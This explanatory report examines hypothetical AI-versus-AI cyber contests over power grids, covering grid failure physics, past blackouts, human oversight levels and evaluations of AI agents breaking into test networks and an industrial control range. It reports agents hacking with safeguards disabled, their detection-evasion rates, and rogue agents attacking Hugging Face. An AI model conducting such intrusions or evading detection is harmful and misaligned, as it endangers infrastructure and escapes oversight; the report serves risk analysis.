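# AI-versus-AI Cyber Contests over Power Grids: Speed, Uncertainty and Crisis Escalation

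## What is an AI-versus-AI contest over a power grid?

An AI-versus-AI contest over a power grid is a cyber conflict in which AI agents choose and carry out the moves of both attacker and defender, without a person approving each move. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to what it finds. No such contest between states is publicly known. People who write about AI and war worry about one because a grid can collapse in seconds, and because a country that suffers a large blackout during a crisis may mistake it for the start of a war.

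In a hypothetical case, two states are in a standoff over a strait. Months earlier, one of them hid an AI agent in the computer network of a power company in the other. As a warning, its leaders now order the agent to black out one port city for an hour. The agent begins switching off substations. A second AI agent, which guards the company's network, detects commands that no engineer would send and cuts the network links to a dozen substations to lock the intruder out. This also prevents the company's own control room from monitoring those substations. The attacking agent finds its route closed and takes another. Power that had flowed through the switched-off substations overloads other lines, and safety equipment disconnects those lines to prevent damage. Six minutes after the order, four provinces have no power. The defender's leaders learn by telephone that the blackout covers a third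 of the country and two naval bases, and they have to work out what the attacker intended.

In this story, each agent did roughly what its owners wanted, and neither malfunctioned. Their combined actions determined the size of the blackout, and the grid's own safety equipment caused much of the damage.

### How a grid stays up

Grids store very little electricity compared with what they deliver, so power stations must constantly produce about as much as customers use. Frequency, the number of cycles alternating current completes each second, shows whether supply matches demand. It is normally 60 in North America and 50 in Europe, and in a conventional power station the generator's speed sets it. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole connected grid, and it rises when supply exceeds demand. Energy stored in the spinning generators briefly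 covers a shortfall and slows the fall in frequency, an effect engineers call inertia. For the same shortfall, frequency falls twice as fast in a grid with half the inertia.

Voltage also has to stay within limits, and unlike frequency it differs from place to place. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal followed an uncontrolled rise in voltage, according to the official inquiry quoted in Stockton's *Weathering the Storm* (2026). That study, for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, is about how the United States could keep a Chinese attack from spreading through its grid.

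High-voltage transmission lines carry bulk power over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines deliver it to homes and shops. A problem in distribution usually cuts power to a neighbourhood or a town, while one in transmission can spread further. The United States has three large transmission networks, the Eastern, Western and Texas interconnections. Stockton points out that their size helps utilities share power and keep ordinary outages short, but the same connections let a disturbance spread from one utility to the next. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each loss of equipment overloads or disconnects more equipment.

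The people in a control room never see any of this directly. They see telemetry, the measurements that sensors send in, and they send commands through supervisory software. Before the 2003 North American blackout, bad input data had made one monitoring tool useless and an alarm system had failed, so operators could not see the full state of the grid as lines went out of service. No attacker was involved, but corrupted data would leave operators similarly uninformed, as would a defending agent that hastily cut the data links.

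Some equipment acts without waiting for the control room. Protection systems consist of relays, which measure conditions such as current and voltage, and breakers, which are very large switches. When a reading crosses a preset limit, the relay opens the breaker and disconnects the line or generator. This does not require AI, and it helps prevent damage, since a violent enough swing in frequency can break generator blades. But a relay responds only to what it measures. In a cascade of failures, healthy lines can show the low voltage and high current of a short circuit, and the relays disconnect them too. American and Canadian investigators found that such disconnections widened the 2003 blackout.

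As a last resort, utilities use load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. Relays can do this automatically when frequency drops. Stockton credits drastic load shedding with saving the Texas grid from a possible total collapse in the winter storm of 2021. In Spain and Portugal, the automatic defences activated as designed, but the system still went down. Operators can also use islanding, which means splitting a grid into parts that run on their own, so that a failure in one part cannot spread to the others.

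A power company runs two kinds of computer network. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing and personnel files. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as breakers and generators. An attacker in the IT network can steal a lot of data without interrupting power. To switch off a substation, an attacker has to reach OT, often through the IT network, and know enough engineering to cause a disruption the grid cannot absorb.

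The difference matters just as much to the defender. Quarantining a suspicious laptop in the billing department will at worst interrupt an employee's work, but if a defensive program quarantines a substation controller, operators may lose sight of part of the grid when they most need to see it. Wilson and Donnelly, in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, a paper for a 2026 European conference, similarly warn that a network that repairs itself could set off cascading system failures by overreacting to harmless events. Much of their technical material comes from security vendors, who have products to sell, but this point doesn't depend on vendors' claims.

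### Where people stand in the decision

Militaries have terms for how much humans take part in a machine's decisions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines them for weapons. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

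Under the first arrangement, a defending agent on a grid would recommend cutting off a substation and wait for an engineer to agree. Under the second, the agent would cut it off and the engineer could reverse the step. Under the third, the engineer would read about it later. A contest counts as AI-versus-AI once people on both sides no longer approve each move, whether or not anyone is still watching. People still set the goals and limits beforehand. A veto takes time to use, so supervision is only nominal if a command takes effect before the engineer has finished reading the alert.

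The two sides may choose differently. A defender might still require approvals after the attacker has dropped them, and would then be under pressure to drop them too.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but it does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". American cyber agents may still be supervised under other rules. The terms are disputed even for physical weapons. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

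Researchers who design defensive agents have mostly been cautious. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes systems for military coalitions that keep people on the loop for high-impact actions, and work that calls for explicit authorisation before an agent does anything irreversible. On a grid, it is hard to know in advance which actions are irreversible. Cutting a data link is easy to undo, but a blackout it causes may not be.

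### Six premises

The worry that a contest like this could turn a crisis into a war is an argument with six premises:

1. Grids fail faster than people can react.
2. States are handing cyberattack over to software.
3. Defenders then have to hand over defence as well, or lose.
4. The agents act on each other quickly, and chance has a large part in how big the blackout gets.
5. Leaders may misread the result as deliberate, and escalate.
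6. Nobody can halt the process in time.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and a chain of six is weaker than it feels when one reads it straight through. Suppose each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all six are true would be 0.8 multiplied by itself six times, or about 26 per cent. (The 80 per cent is only for illustration. Nobody has measured these.)

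Speed is the best documented of the six, but it applies to the final collapse. The conditions for a collapse can build up much more slowly, which gives people time to act.

There is evidence that AI can automate cyberattacks, though so far it comes from outside the grid. In *When AI runs the operations*, an article for Just Security, Kraprayoon and Ee describe a campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty targets and automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Causing a regional blackout is harder than breaking into organisations. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the research organisation GovAI, estimates that an attack causing $100 billion of damage would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week, some ten thousand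 times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record. GovAI found no single technical bottleneck. The hard part seems to be coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets at once. That is a real obstacle to an attack of this size, but a crisis would need a far smaller blackout. GovAI thinks an outage a tenth as costly would be much easier to cause, and even that might be more than enough to frighten a government.

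*AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* argues that defenders must automate, since they can regain parity only by working at machine speed. It bases this on three illustrative cases and the abstracts of fifteen academic articles, which is fairly thin evidence. Utilities have other options, such as making critical equipment inaccessible remotely or running parts of the grid by hand. AI might also help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before a crisis begins, leaving little to contest. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways AI could change cyber conflict and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer about which side gains.

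The claim about chance does not depend on AI. Stockton notes that even a deliberately limited Chinese strike could cause larger outages than China intended, because grids behave in complicated ways. It is less certain that two agents would make this worse. An attacking agent might do nothing for months and act only in short bursts, in which case most of the contest would be slow. Still, the survey of agentic AI found few mechanisms to prevent escalation when attacking and defending agents adapt to each other.

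Misreading is a question about governments rather than engineering. GovAI thinks that fear of retaliation considerably restrains the most capable states "outside active conflict". It is less clear how far this applies in a crisis, which is neither peace nor open war. Misreading can also start before any power is lost. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in an earlier study that states may break into a rival's networks merely to learn how its machine-learning defences work, and that the rival may take the intrusion as a threat whatever the motive.

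Two AI agents may finish their exchange in minutes, but a military response would not necessarily come as quickly. People would still decide whether to respond, unless states automate that decision as well. The widest gap in the argument is probably the step from a fast event in a computer network to a fast decision by a government.

Grids would not be safe even if one of the six premises were false, because a cyberattack that people plan and direct by hand could also provoke a war. Together, the premises support the narrower claim that a war could grow out of a blackout that neither government wanted in the form it took.

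### Where the idea came from

The fear of automatic retaliation is older than today's AI agents. In August 2014, The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reported on an interview that Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked National Security Agency documents, had given to Wired. Snowden described a program called MonsterMind that would watch internet traffic for signs of a foreign cyberattack and could retaliate without human involvement, at the risk of starting a war by accident. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) is more cautious about how far the plan went, describing a system to detect and block attacks, with automatic retaliation suggested for the future.

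As Snowden described it, MonsterMind was a single automatic system facing attackers of any kind. Two years later, automated systems competed against each other in the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held for systems that find and patch software flaws without help. Hendrycks and colleagues later argued that if several states automate retaliation, their systems could react to one another and turn one false alarm into a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's flash crash of 2010.

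Researchers have since widened the subject from retaliation to interaction in general. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues ways that groups of AI systems can go wrong even when each one does what its owner wants, including feedback loops and unintended escalation where armies use AI in command. The paper also allows that robust AI systems might handle conflict better than people do, because they are less prone to some errors of judgement. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies this approach to electricity with a scenario about a smart grid full of AI agents. Three of the four patterns it works through concern energy markets, where the agents are traders, and none of the four involves an attacker fighting a defender.

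*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues, March 2026) gave a name to AI systems that could run whole hacking campaigns alone, at the level of today's top criminal or state-affiliated groups. The same month, the White House published a cyber strategy that promised to adopt AI agents for both "network defense and disruption". *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* uses energy systems as its test case and observes that existing rules assumed people would stay at the centre of decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that when automated discovery, response and counter-response interact, defenders may have less time to understand an incident before its effects spread. It says that whether automation helps or harms security depends on the abilities of both sides and on how the systems are built.

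## How fast does a power grid fail, and when can people step in?

The last stage of a large blackout takes seconds or at most a few minutes, and control room operators can do almost nothing useful in that time. They often have much longer to act beforehand. Operators in Ohio had about an hour between the first important line failure and the collapse in 2003, and operators in Spain had half an hour of warning signs in 2025. In Texas in 2021, operators used the time they had to keep the grid running. None of these events was an attack, so they are evidence about how grids fail, not about what an attacker could do.

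### From milliseconds to weeks

Protection systems act first. When a tree touches a power line, a relay can trigger the line's disconnection in less than a tenth of a second, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the 2003 collapse. But engineers delay "zone 3" relays, which cover faults far beyond the end of their own lines, by one or two seconds so that relays closer to the fault can act before them.

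Over the next few seconds the grid either settles or gets worse. The task force calls a grid "transiently stable" if it rebalances in under three seconds and "dynamically stable" if it takes three to thirty. If frequency falls far enough in this period, automatic load shedding begins.

Conventional generators also respond, through a governor that admits more steam, gas or water when the machine slows down. The governor starts to act within seconds, but a large turbine may need tens of seconds to deliver the extra power, and further reserves follow over several minutes. An idle plant takes much longer. On the day of the Iberian blackout, Spanish operators asked for a gas plant that needed an hour and a half to start.

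Operators take minutes to respond. The measurements on their screens can be a few seconds old, or in some systems a few minutes old. In 2003 the regional coordinator for much of the American Midwest normally ran its main tool for estimating the state of the network once every five minutes. Once they have the data, operators have to understand it, decide what to do and, often, telephone another company.

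Restarting a dead grid takes hours at best. Most power stations need outside electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls, so engineers begin with power from a neighbouring grid or with the few stations that can start without an outside supply, called a "black start". In 2003 some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

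### How quickly frequency falls

When a grid suddenly loses generation, a short formula gives the initial speed at which frequency drops:

rate of fall (Hz per second) = (lost power ÷ system size) × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × H)

H is the inertia constant, measured in seconds. If H is 4 seconds, the spinning machines hold enough energy to supply their full rated output for 4 seconds. System size here means the combined rating of those machines. The 2 appears because a rotor's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a rotor that slows by 1 per cent gives up about 2 per cent of its energy.

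If a 60-hertz grid with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds loses 5 per cent of its supply, its frequency starts to fall at 0.05 × 60 ÷ 8, or 0.375 hertz per second. If automatic load shedding is set to begin at 59.5 hertz, it starts after about 1.3 seconds. With an H of 2 seconds, the frequency falls twice as fast and load shedding starts after about 0.7 seconds. In both cases, this happens before an operator could finish reading the alarm.

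This assumes nothing else responds. In practice, governors and batteries add power, and many electric motors draw less as they slow down, so the fall usually becomes more gradual unless more generators disconnect.

Five per cent is also a lot for a big grid to lose at once. The task force found that on the Eastern Interconnection in 2003, a change of 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, changed the frequency by only about 0.03 hertz. At that ratio, the grid would have to lose about 16,000 MW for the frequency to fall to 59.5 hertz. Frequency becomes a much greater danger once a region has separated from the grid and relies on its own generators, because the same loss is then a larger share of total generation. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the frequency was normal until about four minutes before the cascade of failures ended.

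Engineers can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate lost generation from the rate at which the frequency changed. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the report by Spain's transmission grid operator, lists 834 MW of generation that disconnected within 0.65 seconds. The rate of frequency change implied a loss of about 1,150 MW, so some generators had probably disconnected without anyone recording it.

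### What solar, wind and batteries change

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an electronic device called an inverter turns into alternating current for the grid. Most modern wind turbines also connect through power electronics. None of these sources has a heavy rotor turning in step with the grid's frequency, so they add no inertia unless designed to imitate it. As these sources replace steam and gas turbines, H tends to fall. *Surfing the Wave* (Stockton, 2025) reports that inverter-based plants account for 85 per cent of the new generation that developers plan to connect to the main American grid.

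A turbine resists changes in frequency without being programmed to, whereas an inverter's response depends on its software. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, argues that grids increasingly depend on programmed responses, which work only as well as they are designed, coordinated and maintained. If thousands of inverters have the same poorly chosen setting, they may all disconnect at the same voltage.

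Small installations also leave gaps in what operators can see. About ten minutes before the Iberian blackout, Spain lost nearly 700 MW from plants too small to report their output to Red Eléctrica, many of them presumably on rooftops. In the control room, the loss looked like a rise in demand.

However, an inverter can change its output far faster than a valve can admit steam. A battery with suitable controls can add power within a fraction of a second after frequency falls, which makes up for at least some of the missing inertia. Stockton also expects advanced batteries to help restart dead grids, using "grid-forming" inverters that can create their own steady voltage and frequency instead of following the grid's.

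How much voltage control a country gets from renewable plants depends on its rules. In a slide presentation, EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, notes that Spain had for many years required these plants to be able to control voltage but did not use the capability. Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025, months after the country's April blackout.

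### North America, 14 August 2003

The trouble began at MISO, the regional coordinator. At about 12:15 its estimating tool started giving bad results because it lacked the correct status of one power line. An analyst switched off the tool's automatic five-minute runs and fixed the problem, but forgot to switch the runs back on and went to lunch. At 13:31 a generating unit on Lake Erie shut down, which left the Cleveland-Akron area more dependent on power from elsewhere.

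Shortly after 14:14 the alarm software stalled at FirstEnergy, the utility that served the area. The rest of the computer system kept collecting valid measurements, and operators could have found the trouble by checking the screens one by one, but they didn't know they needed to. The company's IT staff had received automatic messages about failing servers and were working on them, but for more than an hour nobody in the control room realised that the system was not working properly. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy had no record of the disconnection. According to the task force, operators relied on their outdated information and discounted such warnings.

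From 15:05 onwards, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines failed one after another when they touched overgrown trees, although they were carrying less than their normal limit. Power shifted to other lines, which became overloaded. By about 15:46 the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of what FirstEnergy's customers were using, and the task force thought even this might have come too late. Nobody tried to cut demand, and FirstEnergy had no system to do so automatically.

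At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay disconnected Sammis-Star, a badly overloaded line. The line's readings matched those of a short circuit, although there was none, so the relay tripped exactly as its settings required. For the next three minutes the grid still settled into a new balance after each loss. Then the failures sped up, and by 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down. The blackout cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, some forty times the demand that operators would have had to cut off at 15:46.

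The time operators had to step in that afternoon depended partly on settings that others had chosen long before. The task force wrote that a cascade "cannot be stopped by human intervention once started", but its own analysis slightly qualifies this. Without the fast relay settings, overloaded lines might have stayed in service for 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something, and operators might have needed as little as 15 minutes to recognise the problem and cut off customers. The investigators' modelling also suggests that, even as late as 16:09, automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage might have reduced or eliminated the overloads.

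### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout was a voltage failure. Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power, such as a lightly loaded transmission line, raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. In Spain, large conventional power stations were required to absorb it as needed, while most solar and wind plants absorbed an amount proportional to their output, regardless of the voltage. Operators could also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but had to switch them by hand.

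Starting at 12:03, power swung back and forth across the Spanish grid for almost five minutes. Red Eléctrica later traced the swings to a probable malfunction at one solar plant in Badajoz province. Following their protocol, the operators brought more lines into service, reduced exports to France, and set a direct-current link to France to carry a fixed amount of power. They also disconnected some reactors because the swings were pulling the voltage down. These steps worked, as did similar ones when the swings returned at 12:16 and 12:19, but nearly all of them also tended to push the voltage up.

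By 12:22 the voltage was rising across the country, though it remained within its limits. The operators started to reconnect reactors and called for the gas plant with the ninety-minute start-up time, which could have helped to hold the voltage steady. They expected it at 14:00. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the official inquiry's findings by the association of European grid operators. Manual switching was too slow to bring in the rest. The collapse then took 27 seconds:

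| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of wind and solar power with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnected (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency fell, Spain and Portugal lost step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding began |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |
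| 12:33:24 | The Spanish system collapsed |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the inquiry, puts the "point of no return" at 12:33:18 in ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. The automatic load shedding therefore started after the grid could no longer be saved.

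Cutting demand also raised the voltage, because it left lines more lightly loaded, and high voltage was causing generators to disconnect. Relays disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric stations when the frequency reached 49.5 hertz and another 588 MW at 49.3, then began disconnecting other customers at 49. Red Eléctrica found that the relays on its own network all operated at the right thresholds, but the local distribution companies did not supply enough data for anyone to check theirs. After the lines to France opened, the frequency fell by another 0.67 hertz in 1.1 seconds, a rate between those in the two worked examples above. Meanwhile, the direct-current link kept exporting 1,000 MW to France because the operators had, with good reason, fixed its output half an hour earlier.

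Investigators disagree about some of the causes. Red Eléctrica, an interested party, puts much of the blame in its report on power stations that failed to absorb enough reactive power or disconnected when they should have stayed on. ENTSO-E's panel accepts that both happened, but also lists as causes the slow manual reactors and Spain's unusually high voltage limit, which left little room between normal operation and disconnection.

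The role of inertia is more contested. Red Eléctrica considers it irrelevant because more inertia would only have slowed the fall in frequency slightly. The company's web page on the incident (Red Eléctrica, 2025) puts inertia before the blackout above the 2 seconds that ENTSO-E recommends. *Spanish blackout 2025* (Malý, 2025) describes a study by Luis Rouco, a professor at Comillas university in Madrid, who found inertia about 35 per cent below the recommended level and regards the shortage as a cause. The two figures can't both be right unless they measure different things. The sequence of events supports Red Eléctrica on the main point, because the voltage had already started the chain of disconnections before the frequency dropped visibly.

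### Texas, February 2021

In the Texas emergency, a winter storm disabled power stations just as people needed more electricity for heating. The supply shortage made the grid's frequency fall, and operators ordered utilities to cut off customers on a huge scale. Stockton thinks a collapse of the whole Texas grid could have lasted for weeks or more.

Load shedding suits a shortage of this kind, but it was the wrong response in Spain, where the problem was excess voltage. Texas operators also had minutes rather than seconds to order it, and they were willing to do so. Operators may not always be willing, because cutting off heat in freezing weather kills people, and an operator who does it in time can never prove that the grid would otherwise have failed. The 2003 task force recommended legal protection for operators who shed load under approved guidelines, so that fear of lawsuits or retaliation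 would not deter them.

### Before and after the last seconds

People played no part in the final seconds of the 2003 and 2025 blackouts, although nobody had handed control to AI. Automatic relays have performed the fastest actions on power grids for generations. People can choose the relay settings years ahead, act during the slow phase if there is one, and restore power afterwards. If an attacking and a defending AI agent fought over a grid, the defender would probably also matter most in the slow phase. It might have noticed that FirstEnergy's alarms had gone silent, or switched in Spain's remaining shunt reactors in time. It could also repeat the Spanish operators' experience at a higher speed, fixing one problem in a way that worsens another.

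But the slow phases of these blackouts may be a poor guide to an attack. Operators normally run a grid to survive the loss of any single important line or generator, a rule called N-1. Accidents tend to use up that margin one failure at a time. Red Eléctrica counted twelve failures in 2025 that it considered comparable to such a loss. An attacker who disconnected many generators at once could go almost directly to the fast phase. Corrupting the operators' data might achieve much the same with less effort, by keeping them from using the slow phase to respond.

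After the collapse, people have time to act again. Spain re-energised its first substation at 12:43, ten minutes after the blackout, using power from France. By 4:00 the next morning Red Eléctrica had energised every substation on its grid, and by 7:00 it had restored 99.95 per cent of demand. Portugal started with two black-start power stations and needed around twelve hours, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Both countries had friendly neighbours with working grids, and nobody was trying to stop the restoration. Stockton warns that an adversary could keep attacking during restoration and delay it for weeks.

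Governments would have to decide how to respond during those same hours, but engineering evidence can take months to arrive. The 2003 task force published its interim report three months after the blackout, and found no sign of terrorism or deliberate tampering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says* reports that in October 2025, more than five months after the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, said nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack. Officials can give a preliminary view much sooner, but in a crisis they would be doing so while parts of the country were still without power.

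## What can AI attackers do to grid systems today?

In tests, the best AI agents of late 2026 can take over a well-secured company network without human help, and one model has completed a simulated attack on an industrial control network. No agent has been publicly confirmed to have caused a blackout. Human hackers have caused at least three blackouts, all in Ukraine. In the best-documented case, they prepared for at least six months and cut the power for a few hours.

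### Attacks run by people

Four cases make up most of the public record of serious attacks on electricity systems. Investigators have linked all four to Russian hackers.

| Attack | Time in the networks beforehand | Who lost power | Length of outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | At least six months | About 225,000 customers | One to six hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Probably months | Part of Kyiv, about a fifth of the city's demand | About an hour |
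| Ukraine, October 2022 | About four months | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Poland, December 2025 | Months at one plant, unclear elsewhere | Nobody | None |

In 2015 the attackers broke into three distribution companies and switched off about thirty substations by hand, using the companies' own control software. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the attack to a cyberwarfare unit of the Russian military. The attackers also disabled some of the equipment that carried commands to the substations, so utility crews drove out and closed the breakers on site. Breakers opened remotely usually still work, and the crews' ability to close them largely explains why the outage lasted hours rather than days.

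A year later, at a transmission substation near Kyiv, malicious software sent the switching commands. Security researchers later concluded that the attackers had also tried, and failed, to disable protective relays so that equipment might be damaged when engineers restored power. States could therefore automate the final step of a grid attack ten years ago, without AI. But the software followed a script that people had written after studying the substation.

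Ukraine stopped another attack in April 2022, which officials said could have cut off power to two million people. The hackers succeeded in cutting power that October, during a wave of Russian missile strikes. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, thought they may have developed the part of the attack that affected operational technology (OT) in as little as two months. That is the shortest OT development time in the public record, and it was achieved in wartime by an experienced state team against a country it had attacked before.

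In Poland, the attackers hit more than thirty wind and solar sites and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They damaged controllers and cut the remote links to many of the renewable sites, which kept generating power. According to Newsday, authorities in countries including Sweden, Denmark and Norway have also recently warned of Russia-linked hackers targeting infrastructure such as power plants and dams.

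A more recent attack, in July 2026, shut down a British power plant for four days. The Sunday Telegraph blamed hackers linked to Iran, but the British government has not publicly said who was responsible (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*). A government spokesperson called the plant a "small-scale energy generator" and said the wider system was never at risk (The Irish Times, 2026). Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) cites the case in an article on how AI makes such attacks easier. But the government's statement does not mention AI, and skilled people could have shut down one small plant without it.

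The US grid had not suffered a large-scale breach as of March 2026, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026).

### Getting into a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published the most detailed evidence on how well AI agents break into networks. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through alone. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the office IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, the range has nothing to do with electricity.

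AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route for the models to find. The models' only objective was to take administrative control of the research department's Windows computers, and they received no instructions on how to do it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

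Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence, but a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of such a streak. How the models succeeded may matter more than the exact rate. They formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

The test also made several things easier for the models:

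- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on.
- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. They had no login details, but otherwise began much like an attacker who already had a foothold.
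- AISI turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the computers lacked the most recent software updates.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

The safeguards matter less for a conflict between states than for ordinary crime, because a government that trains its own model, or runs one whose weights are freely available, can leave them out. Open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones when AISI tested them in 2025, and the gap was narrower in its next comparison. By August 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, concluded that autonomous attacks on weakly defended company networks were no longer limited to a few closed models, but it did not extend that conclusion to well-defended networks.

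The lack of active defenders is a more serious limitation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security testing company Irregular, gives the model an average success rate of 100 per cent in simulated network attacks but only 52 per cent in evading detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94 and 51 per cent, so the newer model was better at attacking but hardly any better at hiding, at least on these tests. In March 2026 the NCSC similarly described attacks by current models as noisy and fairly easy to detect. This would seriously handicap an attacker who needs to stay hidden for months before a crisis.

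Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", while AISI describes the same model taking over a hardened network every time. Both can be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy lacked some protections that a careful company would have. Neither result settles how the model would do against a power company with a competent security team on duty.

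Agents have also broken into real organisations. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a state-sponsored group used agents to automate most of the work. The Center for AI Safety describes another case, in which rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither case was an attack on a grid.

### Reaching the control systems

Zero Energy ends at the IT network. The OT equipment beyond it is often older, more specialised and different at each site.

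AISI has a separate range for this, called Cooling Tower. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it after getting stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the failure therefore does not show the model is bad at attacking OT. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

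With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The cyber range had no active defenders, and the model started with access to the network.

The result still shows how quickly the barrier between IT and OT can weaken. On The Last Ones, AISI's other early range, which involves a 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview improved from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 in 10 between the same two versions. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both beat that trend. Mythos Preview's first failure on Cooling Tower was in the IT sections, so stronger models may get further into industrial networks just by becoming better at ordinary hacking.

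Frenos, which sells security for industrial systems, ran a larger set of tests on planning. It tested ten AI models almost 17,000 times, including 2,520 attempts to construct complete attack plans (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps towards a particular objective. Three of the ten produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts.

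The other results were far lower. Three models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 per cent of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2 per cent, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2 per cent. Refusals might explain part of the spread, but Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders would find this hard to check. The company has a commercial interest in showing that the threat is serious. It also tested plans on paper, and a plan that looks complete can still fail because a password has changed or a controller doesn't match its documentation.

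Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, thinks AI would be particularly useful once attackers are inside an industrial network, where it could map the systems patiently without the time limits people face. It could still be discovered, however. Sabin notes that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even an unsuccessful attack could interrupt essential operations. An agent told only to explore a utility's network might therefore cause an outage that nobody ordered.

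More realistic tests are starting to appear. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a facility for testing language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. Anthropic gave a U.S. national laboratory access to its Claude model for similar research because the laboratory had physical test equipment that an AI company would not have.

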